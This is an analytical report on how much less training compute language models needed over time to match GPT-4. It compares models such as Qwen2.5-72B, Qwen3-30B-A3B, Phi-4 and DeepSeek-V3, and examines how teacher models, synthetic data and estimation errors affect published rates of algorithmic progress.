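Post-training used to take a negligible share of training compute. DeepSeek-V3's took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip hours, less than 0.2%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 258,000 chip hours. That is about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took.

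Training a small model to imitate a larger one, known as distillation, can avoid most of this compute. Alibaba compared two ways of finishing its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip hours, and distillation took 1,800. Both are small compared with pre-training, which would take more than a million H100 hours at the speeds Meta reports. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

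Counting the compute used to train the larger model can greatly increase the estimate for a distilled model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Alibaba finished training its smaller Qwen3 models by distilling from larger ones. Its flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8×10^24 FLOP by the first method. If all of that is added to the small model's own 7.1×10^23 FLOP, the total is about 5.5×10^24, nearly eight times the original estimate.

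Whether to include the teacher model's training compute depends on who is catching up. The lower figure, which leaves it out, is fair for a developer who can download a strong open-weight teacher. A developer without access to a teacher would have to train one or do without. One teacher can also be used to train several students, so adding all of its compute to each student's total would count the same compute several times.

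Synthetic data, text that a model has written for use in training, raises the same problem but is harder to spot. The Qwen3 training text includes trillions of tokens written by Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 models. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass. If the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did the writing, each trillion tokens took about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which equals a fifth of Qwen3-30B-A3B's training run but only 3% of the flagship's. A smaller model would have used proportionally less. Erdil (2024) explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that synthetic data lets a developer put more compute into each training token without making the model larger. The 6 × N × D rule misses this extra compute because it counts a synthetic token like any other.

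Finally, an estimate of the final training run leaves out experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek did not have to repeat any part of V3's final run, but its published total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained a series of small models, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, to choose the large model's size. A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP would add less than 3% to the large model's 3.8×10^25, but would take more compute than Qwen3-30B-A3B's entire final run. The compute used for experiments can also grow while final runs shrink. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total.

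Leaving a source of compute out of the estimates distorts the trend only if its size relative to the final training run has changed. GPT-4 also required experiments, and if these were as large relative to its final run as they are for later models, omitting them from both doesn't change the ratio. Omitting teacher models and synthetic data probably does change it, because GPT-4 was ahead of every public model at its release, so OpenAI had few stronger models to learn from, if any. These two omissions therefore matter most for recent small models. With them left out, the compute counted for a single run has fallen more than the total a developer starting from nothing would need.

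According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Union's guidelines on general-purpose AI accept compute estimates based on either hardware or architecture, and they include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in training compute. The figure for a model under these rules can therefore be well above the one in a research database, even if both are correct. A compute cap would also need to specify what counts as training compute, or developers could move compute out of the final run and into generating synthetic data.

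### How a few wrong entries can steepen the trend

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, and some of its entries are bound to be wrong. Anyone who calculates the yearly fall in required compute is likely to use its figures. The highest published estimate, about 60× a year, combined them with Artificial Analysis scores. Early versions gave rates as high as 200× because the compute figures were wrong for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that also handles images and sound, and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. The estimate came down to about 60× after the analyst checked the models with the most influence on the trend and corrected some by hand.

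Errors of this size are easy to make, especially for models built on older ones. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that developers adapted to South-East Asian languages by training it on 200 billion more tokens. This extra training took about 8.4×10^22 FLOP. A database that omitted the original Llama training would understate the total about 75-fold.

The same table lists 200 billion further tokens and 1,350 H100 chip hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, also adapted to South-East Asian languages. That entry cannot be right as printed, because each chip would have had to run at more than twice its peak speed. The developers used eight chips, so the 1,350 hours were probably elapsed time rather than chip hours. Multiplying by eight brings the speed down to a normal 28% of peak. Anyone who estimated the added compute from the printed hours would get a figure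 about eight times too low, and would find the error only by comparing the two methods.

Errors in compute estimates do not cancel in a lowest-compute record, as they roughly do in most statistics, because the record keeps only the model with the smallest figure at each capability level. An estimate that is ten times too low will probably set a record, while one that is ten times too high usually drops out because some other model has a lower figure. The exception is the first model to reach a level, such as GPT-4. If its figure is too high, the trend starts too high and, like the underestimates, this makes the trend look too steep.

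Ordinary imprecision also makes the lowest estimate too low. Suppose that ten models reach some level and each took 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimates typically miss by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be around 3.4×10^23, about a third of the true value. This bias doesn't arise when only one model reaches the level, because there is no lowest estimate to select.

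The number of models at GPT-4's level has grown from one to dozens, so the bias grows over time and looks like progress. If the record is accurate at the start and too low by a factor of three two years later, a true fall of 10× a year appears as about 17× a year. Checking the record-setting models by hand, with both methods where possible, removes the worst errors, but it helps less with figures that are off by a factor of two, because they look plausible.

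## Which models reached GPT-4's level, and with how much compute

Other developers matched GPT-4 in 2024, at first with as much compute as OpenAI had used and soon with much less. By April 2025, Alibaba had matched GPT-4 with a model trained on about a thirtieth of the compute, though only when the model reasoned at length before answering.

The ECI is the most useful common measure because Epoch AI publishes it alongside compute estimates for many of the same models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, with a confidence interval from 121.5 to 134.0, so a model that scores a point or two lower may be just as capable.

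MMLU and GSM8K serve as checks. OpenAI ran both on GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, so the fairest comparison is with other base models. Alibaba ran both tests on its own base models and on some from Google, DeepSeek and Meta, and published the scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Its MMLU prompts contained five solved examples, as OpenAI's did, but its GSM8K prompts contained four instead of OpenAI's five.

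| Model | Released | Parameters, billions (active) | Tokens, trillions | Training compute, FLOP | Share of GPT-4's compute | ECI | MMLU, base model | GSM8K, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 1,800 (280) | 13 | 2.1×10^25 | 100% | 126.0 | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70 | 15 | 6.3×10^24 | 30% | 122.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 (21) | 8 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.8% | 124.4 | – | – |
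| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 72 | 7 | 3.0×10^24 | 14% | 125.7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8×10^25 | 181% | 129.1 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 123 | – | 2.1×10^25 | 100% | 127.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72 | 18 | 7.8×10^24 | 37% | 129.4 | 86.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sep 2024 | 32 | 18 | 3.5×10^24 | 17% | – | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sep 2024 | 14 | 18 | 1.6×10^24 | 7.6% | – | 79.7% | 90.2% |
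| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 70 | 15 | 6.9×10^24 | 33% | 127.5 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 14 | 10 | 9.3×10^23 | 4.4% | 131.2 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 (37) | 14.8 | 3.3×10^24 | 16% | 133.1 | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan 2025 | 24 | 8 | 1.2×10^24 | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 27 | 14 | 2.3×10^24 | 11% | 131.1 | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Apr 2025 | 30.5 (3.3) | 36 | 7.1×10^23 | 3.4% | – | 81.4% | 91.8% |
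| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 21 (3.6) | – | 5.5×10^23 | 2.6% | – | – | – |

GPT-4's size and token count come from the unofficial accounts of 2023. Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and the figures for Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are calculated from their parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's estimates for those two models are close, at 7.9×10^24 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP respectively. A dash means that the developer has not disclosed the number, that Epoch AI gives the model no index score, or that Alibaba did not test its base model.

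### Catching up without saving compute

Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model in Epoch AI's data to score above GPT-4. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 a day later. Meta used 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used about the same amount as GPT-4. The two releases showed that more developers could now afford a training run of GPT-4's size and knew how to carry it out, but they are not evidence that reaching GPT-4's level now required less compute.

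The figure for Mistral Large 2, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is less certain than Meta's because Mistral has not disclosed how much text it used. For a model with 123 billion parameters, that figure implies about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used. With Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 55% of GPT-4's compute. Mistral Large 2 may therefore have matched GPT-4 with somewhat less compute, but the estimate is too uncertain to count it as an example.

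Open-weight models took sixteen months to match GPT-4, which was unusually long. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. Part of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the 2026 lag to six months. Under the 5% rule, Qwen2-72B had probably caught up with GPT-4 several weeks before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

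The amount of compute a developer used is a poor guide to how much it needed. On 12 December 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI released an updated Grok-2 and Microsoft released Phi-4. They have almost the same index score (130.8 and 131.2), but Grok-2 took 3.0×10^25 FLOP, 32 times as much as Phi-4. Some large training runs produced models that fell far short of GPT-4. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, took more compute than DeepSeek-V3 and scores only 111.1. To find out how much compute a given level requires, we have to look only at the models that reached it with the least compute.

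### The first cheaper matches

Llama 3 70B came close to GPT-4 in April 2024 with under a third of its compute. It scores 122.7 on the index, a little over three points below GPT-4. Meta then released two improved versions, Llama 3.1 70B in July, which scores 125.5, and Llama 3.3 70B in December, which scores 127.5. All three models are the same size and were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so Llama 3.3 70B passed GPT-4 with roughly the same compute as Llama 3 70B.

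A different index, from Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result. In December 2024, Erdil reported that Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 were the best open-weight models on the index of the time, and that both did better overall than the original GPT-4. Llama 3.3 70B also came within two ECI points of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released less than five months earlier and took more than five times as much compute to train.

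Alibaba matched GPT-4 sooner, with Qwen2-72B in June 2024. It scores 125.7, a quarter of a point below GPT-4, which is a tie given uncertainties of several points on both scores. It used a seventh of GPT-4's compute. Its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, came out in September and scores 129.4. It took 2.6 times as much compute as Qwen2-72B because Alibaba trained it on much more text.

Qwen2.5-72B is the most complete match in the table. Besides its lead on the index, its base model scored 86.1% on MMLU and 91.5% on GSM8K in Alibaba's tests, both below GPT-4's scores but by margins small enough to be chance. It also scored 62.1% on MATH and 45.9% on GPQA, about ten points above the original GPT-4 on each. The prompts for those two tests may have differed, which makes the exact leads unreliable, but prompting alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead on both. By September 2024, a developer could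 therefore match GPT-4 on all of these measures with 37% of its training compute.

The two smaller Qwen2.5 models show which abilities were hardest to match with less compute. All three models were trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. The 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA but scored three points lower on MMLU. The 14-billion-parameter model clearly beat GPT-4 only on MATH, and it gave about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 on MMLU. Going from 72 to 14 billion parameters lowered the MMLU score by 6.4 points but lowered the score on GSM8K, which requires far less knowledge, by only 1.3. Judged on mathematics alone, the 32-billion-parameter model would have counted as a full match for GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute.

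### Matches with a sixth to a twentieth of the compute

DeepSeek-V2 is the hardest case to classify, and its classification matters a lot because it took about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute and came out in May 2024, only fourteen months after GPT-4. Its index score of 124.4 is 1.6 points below the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so strictly it did not match GPT-4. But Epoch AI also scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at only 121.8, and both DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3 70B comfortably beat that.

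The two versions of GPT-4 have overlapping confidence intervals, and at least some of the four-point gap between them is probably because they were given different sets of tests. Even so, the choice of version changes the date when a model first matched GPT-4 with a twentieth of its compute. That date is May 2024 if the target is the June version and December 2024 if it is the March version.

The original March version of GPT-4 is a safer target than the June version, because much less convincing models also come close to the June version's score. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, which has 7.4 billion parameters and came out in April 2024, scores 121.3, half a point below the June version but nearly five points below the original. Training it took 2.1×10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, so accepting near-misses against the June version would imply that the required compute had fallen a hundredfold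 in thirteen months.

Phi-4 used the least training compute of any model with an index score above that target. It took 9.3×10^23 FLOP, 4.4% of GPT-4's compute, and scores 131.2, more than five points higher than GPT-4. The bottom of its confidence interval, 128.0, is also above GPT-4's score, but GPT-4's own interval is wide enough to include Phi-4's score. Denain also found that Phi-4 outperforms older models with the same training compute on both GPQA Diamond and the hardest problems in MATH. Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model released in July 2023, took nearly as much compute as Phi-4 but scores 113.1 on the index, 18 points lower.

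Phi-4 may still have less knowledge than GPT-4. It has the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, which did much worse on MMLU than on arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3 followed two weeks later and is a more convincing match, at 16% of GPT-4's compute. It scores 133.1 on the index, and its base model scored 87.2% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4. The base model fell short of GPT-4 only on GSM8K, where it scored 87.6%, more than four points lower. That weakness did not last after post-training, when Alibaba recorded 90.2% for DeepSeek-V3 on MATH-500, whose competition problems are much harder than those in GSM8K. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, came close to the same result with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. It has the same index score as DeepSeek-V3, but its base model scored 1.2 points below GPT-4 on MMLU.

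Mistral Small 3, from January 2025, used 5.7% of GPT-4's training compute. It has no index score, so the evidence that it matched GPT-4 is indirect. Denain lists it, along with Phi-4, among the models that outperform older ones trained with the same compute. Magistral Small 1.1, a reasoning model Mistral later built from the same family of 24-billion-parameter models, scores 133.2. Mistral's small models were probably at or near GPT-4's level by mid-2025, but it is uncertain whether Mistral Small 3 was already there in January.

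Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 131.1 on the index, clearly above GPT-4, with 11% of the compute. But its base model did worse than GPT-4 on all four tests that both Alibaba and GPT-4's testers ran. It was almost eight points behind on MMLU and almost eleven behind on GSM8K, and its 26.3% on GPQA was barely better than guessing. Either Google's post-training improved the model a great deal, or Alibaba's prompts suited Gemma badly. In both cases the finished model can match GPT-4's average, but the main training run alone did not produce a base model as good as GPT-4's.

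### Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B compared

Two Alibaba models are the clearest example of falling compute requirements. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B on 19 September 2024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B a little over seven months later, on 29 April 2025. Because the same company made both models and ran the same tests on them, comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate other comparisons.

Qwen2.5-72B uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 3.3 billion, or 22 times fewer. Alibaba trained it on twice as much text, which cancels half of that saving, so the newer model took about an eleventh of the older one's compute:

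(72 / 3.3) × (18 / 36) ≈ 11

The scores below are a selection from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Stage | Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | MMLU | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Base model | MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Base model | GPQA | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| Base model | GSM8K | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Base model | MATH | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Base model | EvalPlus (programming) | 65.9 | 71.5 |
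| After post-training | MMLU-Redux (MMLU with corrected answers) | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| After post-training | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| After post-training | MATH-500 | 83.6 | 98.0 |
| After post-training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 18.9 | 80.4 |
| After post-training | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.7 | 62.6 |
| After post-training | MMMLU (MMLU in 14 languages) | 76.9 | 78.4 |

The base models are about equally good. Qwen2.5-72B averages 70.2 on the 15 tests Alibaba ran, and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B averages 69.5. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on ten of the tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the other five, and its largest leads were in programming. Apart from a collection of reasoning puzzles, it trailed most on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by almost five points.

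After post-training, the newer model did better on every test in the table, but its lead varied widely. It scored more than four times as high on AIME 2024 and led by less than three points on MMLU-Redux and MMMLU, which depend more on knowledge. Almost all of the large gains came in subjects where a model can improve its answer by working through more steps.

One reason is that Alibaba tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Qwen2.5-72B has no such mode. Alibaba let the newer model write up to 32,768 tokens on most tests, and even more on AIME. Its small number of active parameters makes up for much of the extra compute this takes. Generating a token takes about 6.6 billion operations for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 144 billion for Qwen2.5-72B, so the newer model used more arithmetic only when its answer was more than about 22 times as long as the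 older model's.

A more serious complication is the compute used to train the newer model's teacher, which was either Qwen3-235B-A22B or Qwen3-32B. Including Qwen3-235B-A22B makes the total only 30% less than for Qwen2.5-72B. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-32B took 7.1×10^24 FLOP, and including that instead brings the total to 7.8×10^24, the same as for Qwen2.5-72B, which eliminates the saving. Alibaba also used the older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to select training questions and grade answers when it post-trained its larger Qwen3 models.

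The base models are therefore the better evidence that the required compute had fallen. Their scores date from before the distillation, when other models had been used only to prepare the newer model's training text. At that stage, the newer model roughly matched Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the compute. Its much higher scores after post-training depended on a larger teacher model, which had to be trained first.

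### The cheapest match by late 2026

Among the models in the table with a solid case for matching GPT-4, Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode used the least training compute, about a thirtieth of GPT-4's. Artificial Analysis also places the much smaller EXAONE 4.0 1.2B above GPT-4, but its score is poor evidence that it is as broadly capable.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has to be compared with the original GPT-4 indirectly, because Epoch AI gives it no ECI score and Alibaba did not test the original GPT-4. Alibaba did test GPT-4o mini, which scores 127.0 on the ECI, one point above GPT-4. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat GPT-4o mini on all 17 tests outside the multilingual group, including MMLU-Redux (89.5 against 81.5), GPQA Diamond (65.8 against 40.2) and creative writing (79.1 against 70.3). It has therefore very probably reached GPT-4's level on tests of this kind.

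Alibaba also tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 129.4 on the ECI. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on most tests, often by a wide margin, but GPT-4o did better on creative writing and on calling software functions. GPT-4o also scored higher on MMMLU and led by seven points on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. Alibaba chose the tests and had an interest in the outcome, but its results still show that Qwen3-30B-A3B knows less, as one would expect of a small model.

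The figure is higher if the base model itself has to match GPT-4 on MMLU, without long reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B falls five points short by that standard, and the match in the table that used the least compute is DeepSeek-V3, at 16% of GPT-4's compute. The gap between 3.4% and 16% comes mostly from how a match is defined. The 3.4% figure applies to a developer who mainly wants a model that can reason and write code, but the figure rises to 16% if the developer also needs GPT-4's stored knowledge.

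OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, may well have matched GPT-4 with even less compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1/38 of GPT-4's compute. It has no index score, but the larger gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, almost 15 points above GPT-4, so gpt-oss-20b could score well below that and still match GPT-4.

The training compute of gpt-oss-20b is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 4.9×10^24 FLOP, but that model's chip hours suggest between 2.1 and 3.2×10^24. If Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-20b is too high by the same factor, the smaller model took between 2.4 and 3.6×10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1/90 to 1/60 of GPT-4's compute. gpt-oss-20b probably matches GPT-4, but without a common set of scores and a firmer compute estimate, it is a weaker basis than Qwen3-30B-A3B for measuring how much less compute a match takes.

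Small models improved a great deal in 2026. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scores 144.9 on the ECI, 19 points above GPT-4 and two points above o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. In April, Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and Google released Gemma 4 31B. Epoch AI's data from late May 2026 has no compute estimates for these three models.

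The size of the Qwen model still limits how much compute its main training run could have taken. With 3 billion active parameters, training on each trillion tokens takes 1.8×10^22 FLOP. If Alibaba used fewer than about 39 trillion tokens, the run took less compute than Qwen3-30B-A3B's. To reach even a tenth of GPT-4's compute, Alibaba would have needed about 117 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as it used for Qwen3. So a model far above GPT-4's level very probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute, not counting reinforcement learning and any teacher models. We can't tell whether it also set a new low for compute without the token count.

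It is less certain that fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters, have reached GPT-4's level with so little compute. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 13B, from December 2024, used 4.6×10^23 FLOP, about 2% of GPT-4's compute. It has no index score, but it probably fell short of GPT-4. Qwen2.5-14B, which is about the same size and came out three months earlier, fell well short of GPT-4 on MMLU despite using more than three times as much compute as OLMo 2 13B.

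Closed models may have matched GPT-4 with less training compute earlier than the open models in the table did. Erdil estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and warned that the figure could be off by a factor of two. At the time, OpenAI was charging $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4. The first version of GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and scores 128.9, so OpenAI passed GPT-4's level with a smaller model two months before Meta passed it with a larger training run. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, since its developer can train it on more text. GPT-4o cannot count towards the record because there is no reliable estimate of its training compute.

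The compute figures for open models are higher than the minimum needed to match GPT-4, because hardly anyone now tries to match it with as little compute as possible. Developers with a few times 10^24 FLOP have used it to go well beyond GPT-4. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, took 3.0×10^24 FLOP, the same as Qwen2-72B a year earlier, but scores 140.6 to Qwen2-72B's 125.7. A smaller run with Moonshot's methods might have matched GPT-4 with much less compute.

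Developers of small models also deliberately use more training compute than the models' scores require. They train on far more text than is efficient because the resulting model is cheaper to run than a larger one of equal ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training text per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have used about 20 times as much text per parameter as recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 formula for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Qwen2.5-72B had about 250 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-30B-A3B had nearly 11,000 per active parameter. A developer who cared only about training compute would probably have trained a larger model on much less text.

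## Calculating how fast the requirement fell

The simplest way to calculate the yearly fall is to compare two models at GPT-4's level. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP and came out on 14 March 2023. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.1×10^23 FLOP and came out on 29 April 2025, 2.13 years later. The compute fell 30-fold in that time, so the yearly fall is

(2.1×10^25 / 7.1×10^23)^(1/2.13) ≈ 4.9

or about 5×. Across the plausible range for GPT-4's compute, from 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP, the answer varies only from 3.5× to 6.7×.

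The choice of end point matters much more. Each row below starts from GPT-4 and ends with a different model.

| End point | Released | Total fall | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 6.4× | 2.8× |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 38× | 4.6× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Apr 2025 | 30× | 4.9× |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 23× | 5.9× |
| DeepSeek-V2 (1.6 index points short of GPT-4) | May 2024 | 21× | 14× |
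| Phi-3-small (almost 5 points short) | Apr 2024 | 100× | about 60× |

These results span the full range of published estimates Barnett quotes, from 3× to 60× a year. The two highest come from models that did not quite match GPT-4 and came out only 13 or 14 months after it. Over so short a time, a slightly lenient definition of a match greatly inflates the yearly rate.

Even shorter intervals give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

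The starting point can mislead in the same way. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its compute and OpenAI did not, exaggerates the yearly fall. Meta used more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and released its model sixteen months later. From Llama 3.1 405B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the requirement appears to fall about 180× per year.

### A line through the lowest-compute record

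Fitting a line through several models makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The method starts with a capability level and keeps only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. It then plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the compute required falls by a factor of 10^s each year.

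If matching GPT-4 means reaching the original model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Qwen2-72B's near-tie counts as a match, the record consists of GPT-4, Qwen2-72B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the line through them, the compute requirement falls by 5.2× a year (0.72 powers of ten). Adding gpt-oss-20b changes the rate to 4.8× a year. Counting DeepSeek-V2 as a match removes Qwen2-72B from the record and gives 5.0× a year, although DeepSeek-V2 gave 14× in the two-point calculation.

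The requirement fell very unevenly, however. For more than a year, nobody matched GPT-4 with less compute. The requirement had fallen sevenfold by June 2024 and 23-fold by December, but Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered it by only another quarter over the next four and a half months.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the same method at many capability levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the late-2025 Artificial Analysis index, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. A model counts toward a level if it scores at or above it.

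| Index score | Models on the record | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 and above | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 and above | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 and above | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 and above | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 and above | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 and above | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
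| 40 and above | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 and above | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 and above | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 and above | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 and above | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

GPT-4 scores 21.5, so the relevant line is the one for scores of 20 and above. It has the most record-setting models, covers more than two years and gives a fall of 8.6× a year. That is higher than the 5× from the Epoch index mainly because Artificial Analysis places some very small models above GPT-4. LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, released on 15 July 2025, set the last record at this level. Over 28 months, a fall of 8.6× a year comes to about 150-fold, far more than the 30-fold fall to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 5× figure is therefore the better choice for a reader who doubts that a model with 1.2 billion parameters can do GPT-4's work.

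The better-known figures from this analysis are averages over all levels. The median is 16× a year. The 60× in the title is a weighted mean, more exactly 57×. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above.

The weighted mean depends heavily on the two steepest lines. Removing the line for 45 and above lowers it from 57× to 25×, and also removing the line for 25 and above lowers it to 17×, close to the median. The line for 45 and above begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took far less compute. As Scher acknowledges, better methods cannot have saved so much compute in a week. The two developers had used very different amounts of compute to train similar models.

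The lines for the lowest levels have a different flaw. They all start with GPT-4 because most earlier models lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 in 2022, but nobody outside OpenAI has a usable figure for its training compute. It probably took less compute than GPT-4, in which case the line for scores of 5 and above starts too high and falls too fast.

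### How much a single model can change

To check whether a few unusual models produced these results, Scher removed the record-setting models one at a time, recalculated the record and refitted the line. For scores of 20 and above, the yearly fall ranged from 7.8× to 33×. EXAONE's release date suggests that it set the last record. If it did, one of these calculations excluded it and still found a fall of at least 7.8× a year. For scores of 10 and above, where only three models set the record, the result ranged from 1.2× to 10 million×. The method therefore gives a usable estimate at GPT-4's level but not at some others.

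The choice of compute estimates also affects the result. When Scher used only those that Epoch AI rates as confident, GPT-4 was excluded, so the line for 20 and above began with Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the yearly fall rose from 8.6× to 40×. Llama 3.1 405B's compute figure is more reliable than GPT-4's, but the model is the wrong starting point for this question because GPT-4 had reached that level earlier with about half the compute.

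*A Rosetta Stone* used a similar method on its own capability scale and found the same instability. It sorted models into overlapping ranges 0.3 units wide and fitted a line through the lowest-compute record in each. The range from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4's score of 1.60, gave a rate of 10× a year. The range from 1.3 to 1.6, which overlaps two-thirds of that range, gave 300×. Across all ten ranges, the results ran from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

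One reason is that a model at the bottom of a range counts as equal to one at the top. Each range spans 0.3 units of capability, which on the paper's central estimate corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute when methods stay the same. The lowest compute recorded for a range can therefore fall about sixfold without any improvement in methods, if the first model is near the top and a later one is near the bottom. Scher avoided this by counting only models that reached or exceeded a fixed score. *A Rosetta Stone* treats its own results from grouping models into ranges as a rough check and puts them in an appendix.

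A commenter on Scher's post argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were responsible for the high rates. Their developers, the commenter said, had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so these models were much easier to catch up with than one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter conceded that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the mean had changed a lot for so few data points, and preferred the median.

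They also disagreed about reasoning models. Scher counted training models to reason at length as an improvement in methods like any other, and argued that the cost of running a model is usually too small to matter for catastrophic risk. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good measure of the total cost of an ability, but that long reasoning had made it a weaker one. Scher is right if a developer is short only of training compute. But if the developer also has to serve many users with few chips, and its new model needs ten times as many tokens, the drop in training compute overstates the savings.

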